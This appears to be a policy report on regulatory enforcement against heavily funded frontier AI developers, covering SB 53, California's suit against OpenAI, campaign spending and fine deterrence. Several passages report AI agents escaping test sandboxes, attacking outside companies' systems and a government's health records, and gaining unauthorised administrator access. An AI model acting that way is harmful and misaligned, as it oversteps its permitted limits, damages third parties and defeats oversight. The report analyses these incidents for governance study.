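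Regulators had an earlier chance to use SB 53. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework, which the law now made binding (Fortune, 2026). Altman had said the coding model was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the framework required extra safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

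The dispute shows a weakness of letting companies write the rules that regulators enforce, since it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague promise. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and by early December 2026 no enforcement action under the law had become public. Bonta may have thought the Midas Project's claim was weak, or may be investigating it privately.

SB 53 is narrow partly because the industry resisted a broader law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, after eight members of Congress from California took the unusual step of intervening. Newsom argued that rules covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security. He signed SB 53 the next year, after Wiener softened it to overcome companies' opposition.

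If companies use their money to narrow a law, officials later have nothing to enforce. A count of cases would miss this effect, and the officials' inaction wouldn't be forbearance. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expects investigations anyway may prefer clear rules, especially if they also bind its rivals.

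### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation after the attack. OpenAI then received a subpoena for documents on 30 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The lawsuit came four months after the accident, which is quick given that the SEC says its fraud cases can take two years or more.

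The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges negligence followed by concealment. Attorney General Bonta claims that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive but deliberately removed their protections for testing. He also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had already escaped and were using other people's computers. Throughout this period, he claims, OpenAI assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control.

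Bonta also says OpenAI's agents attacked databases of computer code, public information websites and a foreign government's health records, and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

The gap supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public, but how much it matters depends on how serious the undisclosed cases were. An agent briefly opening a file it shouldn't have is much less serious than 700 agents attacking another company. Outsiders can't tell how serious the cases were, and Bonta blames OpenAI for that, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages to outside parties.

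The first of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law suits the alleged false assurances well, because the state can compare what OpenAI told people about its safeguards with what happened.

The second claim is public nuisance, which means interfering with a right that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that unsafe tests threaten anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet, including hospitals, banks and power grids. The California Attorney General's Office argues in a press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

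Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court used it to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company that sold opioids. OpenAI could argue that the July attack harmed one company, which can sue on its own, and that a risk of future attacks is not yet an injury to the public. California could reply that lead paint was also a danger officials wanted to remove before it hurt more children.

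The state is asking for several remedies:

- court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger
- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant
- repayment of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly
- the surrender of profits from the alleged violations

Court orders could matter most, because a judge could in principle tell OpenAI how to isolate and monitor its tests, which SB 53 leaves each company to decide.

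OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. The company also pointed to its published technical reports and stronger safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI had promised in August to use more isolated sandboxes, limit internet access more tightly and devote more computing power to monitoring its models' reasoning.

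Pusateri is right that the problem is wider than one company. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system, and it did so and then went further than he had asked. But he wanted it to escape, and no developer besides OpenAI is known to have let hundreds of agents attack another company for days without noticing. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading people and withholding evidence, and those accusations would apply even if other companies' models had escaped too.

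The money OpenAI raised did not stop California Attorney General Rob Bonta from suing it. Investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, far more than when he approved its restructuring, and he sued after that. The accident explains why he became tougher. An election or a change in the law does not, because he remained attorney general throughout and sued under laws much older than the company. Growing expertise in his office may also have contributed. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reports that he was expanding its AI staff.

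### Other states' lawsuits

On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's risks while marketing it to children. His office called the case the first of its kind by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The complaint has ten counts, including fraud, negligence and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general brought a consumer protection case over the safety of OpenAI's chatbot. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California joined them.

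Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta is a Democrat, so party loyalty doesn't explain who sues. State attorneys general win elections partly by protecting consumers, and a famous company with hundreds of millions of users is an attractive target. This fits the theory that growth brings more enforcement. However, the lawsuits are all less than a year old and could still be dropped. The SEC dropped its case against Coinbase after about 20 months.

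### Europe's gentler start

The EU AI Office's powers to inspect and fine began on 2 August 2026, but the office has said it prefers to work with companies before punishing them. Under the AI Act, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with a provider before demanding information or ordering a change. The Commission has promised a more cooperative approach to companies that sign its voluntary code of practice, and may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

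The office also can't yet pursue every model, because providers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance. Fewer cases in the first year would therefore be weak evidence that officials were afraid of rich companies.

The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but most will now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices will start in August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards were not ready. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause, including the aircraft maker Airbus and Mistral, a heavily funded French AI developer. Industry probably influenced the timing, but most of the companies were long-established firms that wanted to use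 AI, and the delay is a change in the law, not a decision by regulators to hold back from enforcing it.

The Commission took its toughest action against a frontier developer's product under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children and spread them on the social network X. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings against X to determine whether it had assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok.

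Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened investigations earlier that month. All three regulators opened their inquiries within three weeks of 6 January, when xAI announced a $20 billion funding round, one of the largest private investments in history. xAI has said that it stops users from making such images where they are illegal.

### Few fines

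Regulators have fined frontier developers very little. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million over its use of personal data to train ChatGPT, after an inquiry that followed a data breach. OpenAI contested the fine in court. A year later the European Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. Neither fine was for building or testing a dangerous model.

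The limited enforcement so far may partly reflect timing, since the EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for only four months and SB 53 is less than a year old. But the record would look much the same if regulators were choosing not to enforce the rules.

### What prompted each step

The table separates steps that followed an accident or reported harm from those that regulators would probably have taken anyway.

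| Date | Regulator and step | Type | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure | Negotiated conditions | OpenAI's own plan; the warning about children followed a reported suicide |
| Dec 2025 | FTC cancels its order against Rytr | Leniency | A review of old orders that the White House had requested |
| Jan 2026 | European Commission, Britain and California investigate Grok's images | Inquiry | Reported harm |
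| Jun 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | Lawsuit | Reported harm to users |
| Aug 2026 | EU AI Office requests information | Inquiry | New powers |
| Sep 2026 | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | Inquiry | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Oct 2026 | FTC sends demands to OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry | Safety incidents at several companies |
| Oct 2026 | Group of states sues OpenAI | Lawsuit | Alleged harm to users, including children |
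| Nov 2026 | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit | The attack on Hugging Face and other lost agents |

Every lawsuit followed a reported harm or an accident rather than a routine inspection. A frontier developer in the United States is unlikely to face a case until something goes wrong in public, however much its investors have put in.

Regulators who wait for accidents also depend on someone reporting them. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed a model escaping its test environment. KQED noted that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI doesn't mean nothing similar had happened there. The FTC's first two targets were OpenAI and Anthropic. If regulators keep investigating mainly the companies that admit to problems, other developers will have a reason to stay quiet.

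## Does the crypto and prediction-market experience carry over to AI?

Part of the experience carries over. Money helped crypto firms keep fighting in court until new leaders took over the SEC, and frontier AI developers have far more of it. But the AI industry's campaign spending has achieved little so far, its products can harm people who never chose to use them, and no single agency regulates it.

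### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing and a private sale of shares raised $119.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is more than venture funds put into the entire crypto industry between 2018 and mid-2025. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March. It raised another $11 billion in November and might raise up to $9 billion more, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has owned xAI since February. It raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), though only part of that will go to AI.

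| Who | Money raised | Date | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $119.5 billion | Nov 2026 | About $1.5 trillion |
| OpenAI | $122 billion | Mar 2026 | $852 billion |
| OpenAI | $11 billion so far | Nov 2026 | $1.25 trillion |
| xAI, before it joined SpaceX | $20 billion | Jan 2026 | |
| All crypto companies, from venture funds (sum of Riccio's yearly totals) | $94.8 billion | 2018 to Jun 2025 | |
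| Kalshi | $1 billion | Oct 2026 | $40 billion |
| Polymarket | Up to $2 billion | Oct 2025 | About $8 billion |

Spending on data centres is larger still. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Not all of that pays for AI, but the increase alone, $315 billion, equals about 1% of US annual output. The US economy usually grows by 2% to 3% a year, so AI could account for a large part of its recent growth. The true share is smaller than this comparison suggests, because the companies import many of their chips and build some data centres abroad. Even so, regulators may have to worry that acting against AI companies would slow the whole economy, a risk the SEC did not face when it sued Coinbase.

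Investors don't seem to expect regulators to cost AI companies much. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its first target of $70 to $78 (The Business Times, *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion*, 2026). It did so about three weeks after the FTC demanded testimony from its executives and two days after California sued OpenAI. Buyers may have expected leniency, or they may have thought the company's growth would far outweigh any penalty.

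### What dependence could do to a regulator's resolve

By July, OpenAI had promised more than $665 billion to suppliers of chips and data centres. If a court made it stop training models for six months, some of those suppliers might not get paid on time, and the banks that lend to them could lose money too. Anthropic's suppliers AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm bought $26 billion of its shares in the private sale. A severe order against one developer could therefore lower the share prices of several of the world's largest companies, which many people hold through their pensions.

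This gives AI developers structural power, which should matter most when regulators consider their most severe measures. An order to stop training threatens data centres, but a demand for documents or a modest fine doesn't. If dependence on investment makes regulators hold back, they will probably still investigate AI developers but settle for promises where they might otherwise have stopped a model.

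Voters have complicated this by rejecting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in the November 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Goldman Sachs then warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Lindblom assumed that a government suffers when it loses investment, but these voters chose to keep nearby investment out, so a mayor or a state attorney general may gain votes by being tough. Federal officials have more to lose from being tough because they answer for national growth.

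### Campaign money and the midterms

In February, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described technology leaders who hoped to repeat crypto's success in the 2024 elections. Their super PAC, Leading the Future, supports light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture firm had backed Coinbase, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. NOTUS (2026) reported that the group and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

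Unlike crypto, AI also has wealthy donors who support regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, a network that wants binding rules for frontier developers, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*. Teachers' unions and AI workers funded another group, and Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen supports one that sides with Public First. By Gage's count, the groups that wanted light regulation spent $27.9 million on the midterms and their opponents spent $44.4 million. Stan uses a different tracker, which puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

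Leading the Future entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all of them. Of the three, it spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina, where it put $4.8 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Its clearest success came in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Bores lost even though Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of the year (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

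The candidates may have lost more because of their party than because of AI. All three of its losing candidates were Republicans, and Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim thinks the issue decided few votes outside some local contests. Politicians evidently thought it mattered. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found paid advertising about holding technology companies to account in 136 races, compared with two advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, so it has reason to emphasise this.

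Crypto's political record also looks weaker than it did. The industry helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and spent $64 million in 2026 to keep him from returning to the Senate, but he won. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). White argues that much of the industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of its money, and that fear should now be smaller.

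None of this changed who runs the federal agencies. Crypto's main victory came with a new president, who could replace the head of the SEC, and the next presidential election is in 2028. Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and plans to continue. The AI industry could also spend far more than it has. One percent of OpenAI's March funding round would be about five times what all the crypto and AI super PACs spent on the midterms.

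### The government as customer, and the shortage of experts

The SEC and the CFTC didn't need anything that crypto firms or prediction markets sold, but governments buy AI. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, warn that governments already depend deeply on technology companies' infrastructure. An agency that relies on a developer's model has a reason to object if another agency wants to restrict that model.

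Selling to the government also gives officials a way to punish a company, because they can take its contracts away. Anthropic was exposed to this when it quarrelled with the Defense Department over military use. Government contracts are therefore likely to protect a developer mainly when the government favours it and officials would find it hard to switch to a rival. That could make enforcement depend more on a company's relations with the president, as may have happened in crypto.

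Regulators also know less about AI than they did about crypto. Many crypto transactions appear on public ledgers, and SEC lawyers had decades of experience with financial fraud. Outsiders can see how an unreleased AI model behaves only if its developer lets them. OpenAI, for example, had publicly disclosed only about a third of the losses of control it reported to California. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who recognise their own ignorance ask the dominant technology companies for advice, though these companies have an interest in the answer. Birhane and colleagues point out that the same companies control much of the data, computing power and funding that independent researchers need.

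The companies' hold on expertise could lead to forbearance if officials suspect a violation but accept the company's own account of how serious it is. Officials who don't enforce a rule only because they don't know it was broken aren't showing forbearance.

### Two studies of capture in AI policy

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on US AI policy what regulatory capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that gave some goals too much weight. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven thought that officials deferred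 to companies because of their status, which is the mechanism Kwak described in banking.

The interviews show what informed people believed was happening, but they can't show that any company changed a policy. Only seventeen people were interviewed, and a different selection of experts might have had different worries. The study was done before US regulators had brought many cases against AI developers, so it is mostly about how governments write rules.

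Birhane and colleagues tried to measure capture from news reports. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring former officials and ignoring existing laws, and looked for them in 100 articles. They had collected 25 of the articles because these concerned capture, and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. They counted 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and the evasion of laws such as those on copyright and privacy.

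The choice of articles made a large difference. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the researchers had collected and in 3% of those from Reuters. Two people labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then discussed each disagreement until they agreed or dropped the label. The researchers don't claim to measure how much capture occurs or what it causes.

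They also use the word more broadly than Carpenter and Moss would. Their list includes exaggerating what AI can do and governments repeating an industry's arguments, though an official who repeats an argument may sincerely agree with it. The finding about evading laws is still directly relevant to enforcement, because it suggests that companies may gain as much from breaking existing rules as from weakening new ones.

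### Where AI differs

People who lost money on crypto had usually chosen to buy it, and people who lose money on Kalshi have chosen to bet. But AI can also harm people who made no such choice. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of a company that had not agreed to take part in any test, and parents may know nothing about a chatbot until it harms their child. Regulators are less likely to hold back when outsiders are harmed, because voters sympathise with victims who didn't knowingly take a risk. This applies only to harm that people can see. Few voters will hear about a badly isolated test that happened to cause no damage, so a regulator could ignore it with little political risk.

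The concentration of capital in AI probably makes violations harder to punish severely but easier to notice. The SEC could sue one crypto exchange while others carried on, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and chipmakers, cloud companies and many shareholders depend on each of them. A few companies can also organise more easily than thousands can, as Stigler argued. But a regulator with ten experts can watch five companies much better than five thousand.

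Some developers ask for binding rules. Anthropic has paid for campaigns in favour of them, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law after the Hugging Face attack. A regulator who enforces such a rule can point out that part of the industry wanted it, which makes lax enforcement a little less likely. But companies that want rules for everyone may still resist enforcement against themselves, and critics suspect that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Crypto firms asked for new rules too, and the SEC then cited the lack of them as a reason to drop its cases. If Congress spends years debating an AI law, officials could use the same excuse.

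The United States has no dedicated AI regulator comparable to the SEC, so enforcement falls to the FTC and the states. Gaps in their powers mean they bring fewer cases, but don't make them less willing to enforce the rules. Dividing enforcement also has the advantage of making a general retreat less likely. When the SEC's leaders changed their minds about crypto, they could end most of the important cases at once, whereas an AI developer that wins over the FTC still has to deal with dozens of attorneys general from both parties.

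Leading the Future's proposal for a single national set of rules could remove that advantage. If a federal law displaced state AI laws and left enforcement to one agency, AI would look much more like prediction markets, where the CFTC has sued states to stop them from acting. One presidential appointment could then change enforcement across the country. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI companies might come to influence a central regulator. It says the regulator might just as easily serve teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose jobs AI threatens, and would then probably be too strict.

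### Is restraint justified?

Leniency can also be the right policy. Supporters of light regulation argue that strict rules would help China by slowing American developers. If a country's military strength and economy come to depend on AI, a regulator who delays its developers by a year could do great harm to the public as well as to investors. Crypto's supporters also talked about keeping the industry in America, but falling behind in crypto would matter much less.

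The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on what the regulator wants to do. An order to halt training for a year might well shrink the United States' lead. A penalty for false statements about safety wouldn't take much of researchers' time, and an order to isolate tests properly might even help the United States compete, since a developer that can't contain its own agents may also struggle to keep foreign spies out. Competition with China therefore justifies some restraint in imposing the most severe sanctions, but very little in investigating or fining developers.

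Uncertainty about risk is another reason to wait. Nobody knows how dangerous the next models will be, and a judge who decides a case too early might impose safeguards that soon become useless. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that lawmakers who regulate in haste may give the industry more influence over the rules. But some damage from AI could be hard to undo, and a regulator who waits for certainty may not act until after a disaster. Uncertainty is also a reason to investigate, because regulators can use subpoenas and inspections to find out what companies already know.

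Officials who hold back for these reasons should treat a small developer the same way as a rich one. The FTC's leniency towards Rytr, a small company, fits a sincere belief in light regulation. It would be much more suspicious if an agency cited China when it dropped a case against OpenAI and then pursued a start-up for the same conduct.

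## Can a fine deter a company that has raised billions?

A fine can deter even a very rich company if it is large enough and likely enough. The maximum penalties in American AI laws are usually too weak to do this, mainly because they are tiny compared with what a developer could gain by breaking the rules. A court order that takes a model off the market would cost the developer far more, but regulators are more reluctant to seek one.

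### The basic rule

Economists usually start from an essay on crime that Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprinted version, assumed that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Suppose a violation brings a company a gain G, and there is a chance p that it will have to pay a penalty F. On average the company ends up with

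(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF

so a regulator deters the violation when

pF > G

If the gain is $1 million and the chance of punishment is 25%, the penalty must exceed $4 million.

The chance of punishment, p, is the chance that an agency notices a violation, multiplied by the chances that it pursues the case and wins. If an agency notices half of all violations, pursues 80% of those and wins half of its cases, p is 20%, and the penalty must be more than five times the gain to deter violations. If investors' influence leads the agency to pursue only 20% of the violations it notices, p falls to 5%, and the penalty must be more than twenty times the gain. That drop in enforcement weakens deterrence as much as cutting every fine by three-quarters.

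Regulators' mistakes also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in their encyclopedia entry *law, public enforcement of* that punishing the innocent reduces deterrence as much as letting off the guilty, because a company gains less by obeying if it may be punished anyway. If an agency lets off 20% of the guilty companies it investigates and punishes 10% of the innocent ones, only 70% of the deterrent effect remains. This gives some support to the crypto firms that complained they couldn't tell how to comply.

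In principle, an agency with few staff can compensate with enormous fines, since a 1% chance of paying $100 million costs as much on average as a 10% chance of paying $10 million. A penalty cap prevents this. Even without a cap, the two deter equally only if the company is indifferent to risk. According to Becker, people who enjoy risk respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size. Studies of seven serious crimes across US states found that the chance of conviction usually had a bigger effect than the size of the punishment, though most of the offenders were not running companies.

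Polinsky and Shavell would set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of punishment, regardless of the company's gain. Suppose an unlicensed product earns a company $10 million and does $4 million of harm, and the regulator catches half of such companies. The fine should be $8 million. The company then expects to pay $4 million and goes ahead, which is the right result if the harm is that small. Some crypto firms would say this describes their registration cases. That argument doesn't help a developer whose unsafe test might do billions of dollars of damage, because the right fine would then be far larger than the gain.

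### Too poor to punish

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) suggests that a company with billions in the bank is easier to deter than a poor one. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because nobody can collect the rest. In the same way, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose at most $100 million. In Shavell's model, companies that must pay for any harm they cause take more care as their assets grow, so raising money should make a company safer.

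The law professor John Coffee described a related problem, which he called the "deterrence trap", in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime and had an 8% chance of conviction. Deterring it would take a fine of more than $12.5 million, which it couldn't pay. Raising the fine beyond what the company can pay adds no deterrence, and a company can't be sent to prison instead. Coffee thought the trap was common because companies can hide safety violations more easily than price-fixing, which usually involves many firms and therefore many people who might talk.

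A start-up that raises $5 billion escapes Coffee's trap because it could easily pay the $12.5 million. But the fine would still be too small if the law capped it at $1 million. The legal maximum usually limits fines on rich companies, while poor ones usually run out of assets first.

Some AI accidents might cost more than even the richest developers could pay. Suppose a careless test has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer is worth $100 billion. If it pays only after a disaster, its expected cost is at most $100 million, although the expected harm is $1 billion. Polinsky and Shavell suggest punishing the dangerous act instead of the damage. In their example, regulators can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank before the tank leaks. If the developer were certain to be caught running the test, a $1 billion fine, which it could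 afford, would be enough.

### How a large war chest matters

Under the basic rule of deterrence, a $10 million fine is the same loss to a company with $20 million as to one with $20 billion, so wealth alone is a poor reason for a larger fine. In *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, Polinsky and Shavell (1990) found that the best fine is generally lower than the wealth of the richest offenders.

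Money still weakens the deterrent in other ways. A company that can spend $1 billion on growth gains more from entering a market a few months early. It can also afford to fight a fine, which reduces the chance that it will ever pay. And it can set aside the money in advance and treat the fine as a cost of doing business, whereas a small company may fear bankruptcy.

The investors' position may also favour risk. Shareholders can lose what they put in and nothing more, and Coffee, in *Crime and the Corporation*, notes that this always limits how far punishing a company can hurt them. Suppose a fund owns 10% of a start-up that has two plans:

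- The careful plan makes the company worth $1.5 billion for certain, so the fund's share is $150 million.
- The reckless plan has a 20% chance of making it worth $10 billion. Otherwise it causes an accident that does $2 billion of harm, and the company goes bankrupt.

The fund's share of the reckless plan is worth $200 million on average, so the fund prefers that plan. Once the harm to everyone else is counted, the reckless plan is worth only $400 million on average, far less than the careful one. Raising the fine for the accident from $2 billion to $20 billion would not change the fund's choice, because a bankrupt company would pay neither, but lowering the chance of getting away with it from 20% to 14% would. Investors in this position behave like Becker's risk-lovers, and a regulator should worry more about catching violations than about the size of the fine.

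The effect should fade as a company becomes valuable, because its shareholders have more to lose. OpenAI's shareholders, for example, held stakes worth about $1.25 trillion in late 2026. Founders and employees may also be more cautious than venture funds if most of their wealth is in one company.

### Polymarket's seven hours

By late 2026, Polymarket was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $1.8 billion a year, or roughly $205,000 an hour. Its $1.4 million fine from 2022 equals a little under seven hours of that revenue.

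Comparing the CFTC's $1.4 million fine with Polymarket's current size is unfair to the regulator, because the company was far smaller when it was fined in 2022. The fine should instead be compared with what Polymarket expected to gain by operating without a licence, which outsiders don't know. If getting a licence in 2020 would have cost it $5 million in fees, lawyers and delay, and it thought it had an even chance of being caught, the fine would have had to exceed $10 million to deter it. In 2025 Polymarket paid $112 million, eighty times the fine, for a licensed exchange, but licences were probably worth much more during that boom than in 2020.

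Polymarket, then a young company, might not have been able to pay a $10 million fine in 2022. By the time it could afford almost any fine, the violation was years old. Regulators may often face this problem with fast-growing start-ups, which break the rules a few years before they have the money to pay a large fine.

Polymarket was also shut out of the US market, and missing that market during the 2024 election probably cost it more than the $1.4 million fine, unless many Americans continued to trade there anyway.

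### What the AI laws allow

California's AI safety law, SB 53, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and gives private citizens no right to sue, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

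Both states had considered much larger penalties. Amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have tied penalties to the cost of computing power, capped at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones (Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*). Unlike the current penalties, those would have grown as investors put more money into training.

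Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, forty times the $500 million above which California and New York apply their strictest duties. It gains $200 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model early, and has a 20% chance of being punished. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to deter it. The table shows how many violations, each penalized at the maximum, would add up to that sum.

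| Law | Maximum penalty | Violations needed to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million each | 1,000 |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million each | 334 |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 each | 400,000 |
| Florida's consumer protection law | $10,000 each | 100,000 |
| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover, here $600 million | A single maximum fine falls short |

Of these laws, only the EU's has a cap on fines that rises with the company's income. Its maximum fine would deter the imaginary developer if the chance of punishment were above one-third. The vetoed California bill could also have been a strong enough deterrent. If the model had cost $1 billion in computing power, the fines for a first violation and three later ones would have totaled $1 billion.

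The results depend heavily on how much the company is assumed to gain by breaking the rule. If the safeguard cost only $100,000 to keep, the expected penalty of $200,000 for a single SB 53 violation would be enough to deter the company from dropping it. The American AI laws may therefore work reasonably well for cheap duties, such as publishing a document, and badly for expensive ones, such as delaying a release.

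### How to count violations

Most of these totals depend on what a court counts as one violation. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and normally send the state a summary of its internal risk assessments every three months (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025)). A developer that released six models in a year and ignored all these duties would commit about eleven violations. It would owe at most $11 million in California, or $31 million under New York's law.

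Violations of the framework itself are harder to count because SB 53 doesn't define a single violation. If a company promises to isolate its tests and then runs 100 tests without doing so, it may have broken its framework once or 100 times. Even 100 violations would bring only $100 million in fines, a tenth of the amount needed in the hypothetical case.

The older consumer laws have much smaller caps per violation, but courts can count violations by the number of messages or people. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. In California's case against OpenAI, a judge might count only the 80 or so times the company lost control of its agents, and the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law would then be about $200,000 per defendant.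 If the judge instead counted a million Californians who had read a false promise about safety, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, so this law could produce the largest penalty despite having the smallest cap per violation.

Judges rarely impose the maximum on every count. California's Business and Professions Code section 17536, a similar law on false advertising, requires courts to impose a penalty for each violation and to consider the circumstances, including the defendant's net worth, when setting the amount. A company's wealth can therefore increase its fine, but not above $2,500 per violation.

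### Punishments other than fines

The basic rule leaves out everything a company loses besides the fine. If L stands for those losses, a regulator needs

p × (F + L) > G

and L can be much larger than F. Suppose half of the imaginary developer's revenue comes from one model, and a court suspends it for two months. The company loses about $1.7 billion in revenue, though less in profit because it also saves some costs. But regulators may be reluctant to go that far with a company that so many others depend on. If the chance of a suspension is only 2%, its expected cost is at most $34 million, well below the $200 million gain.

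Making a company surrender its profits, as California wants OpenAI to do, can deter it only if punishment is certain. A company with a 20% chance of losing its gain from breaking a rule still keeps 80% of that gain on average. A court may also have no profit to take from many heavily funded start-ups, because they lose money and their gain from breaking a rule is a higher share price.

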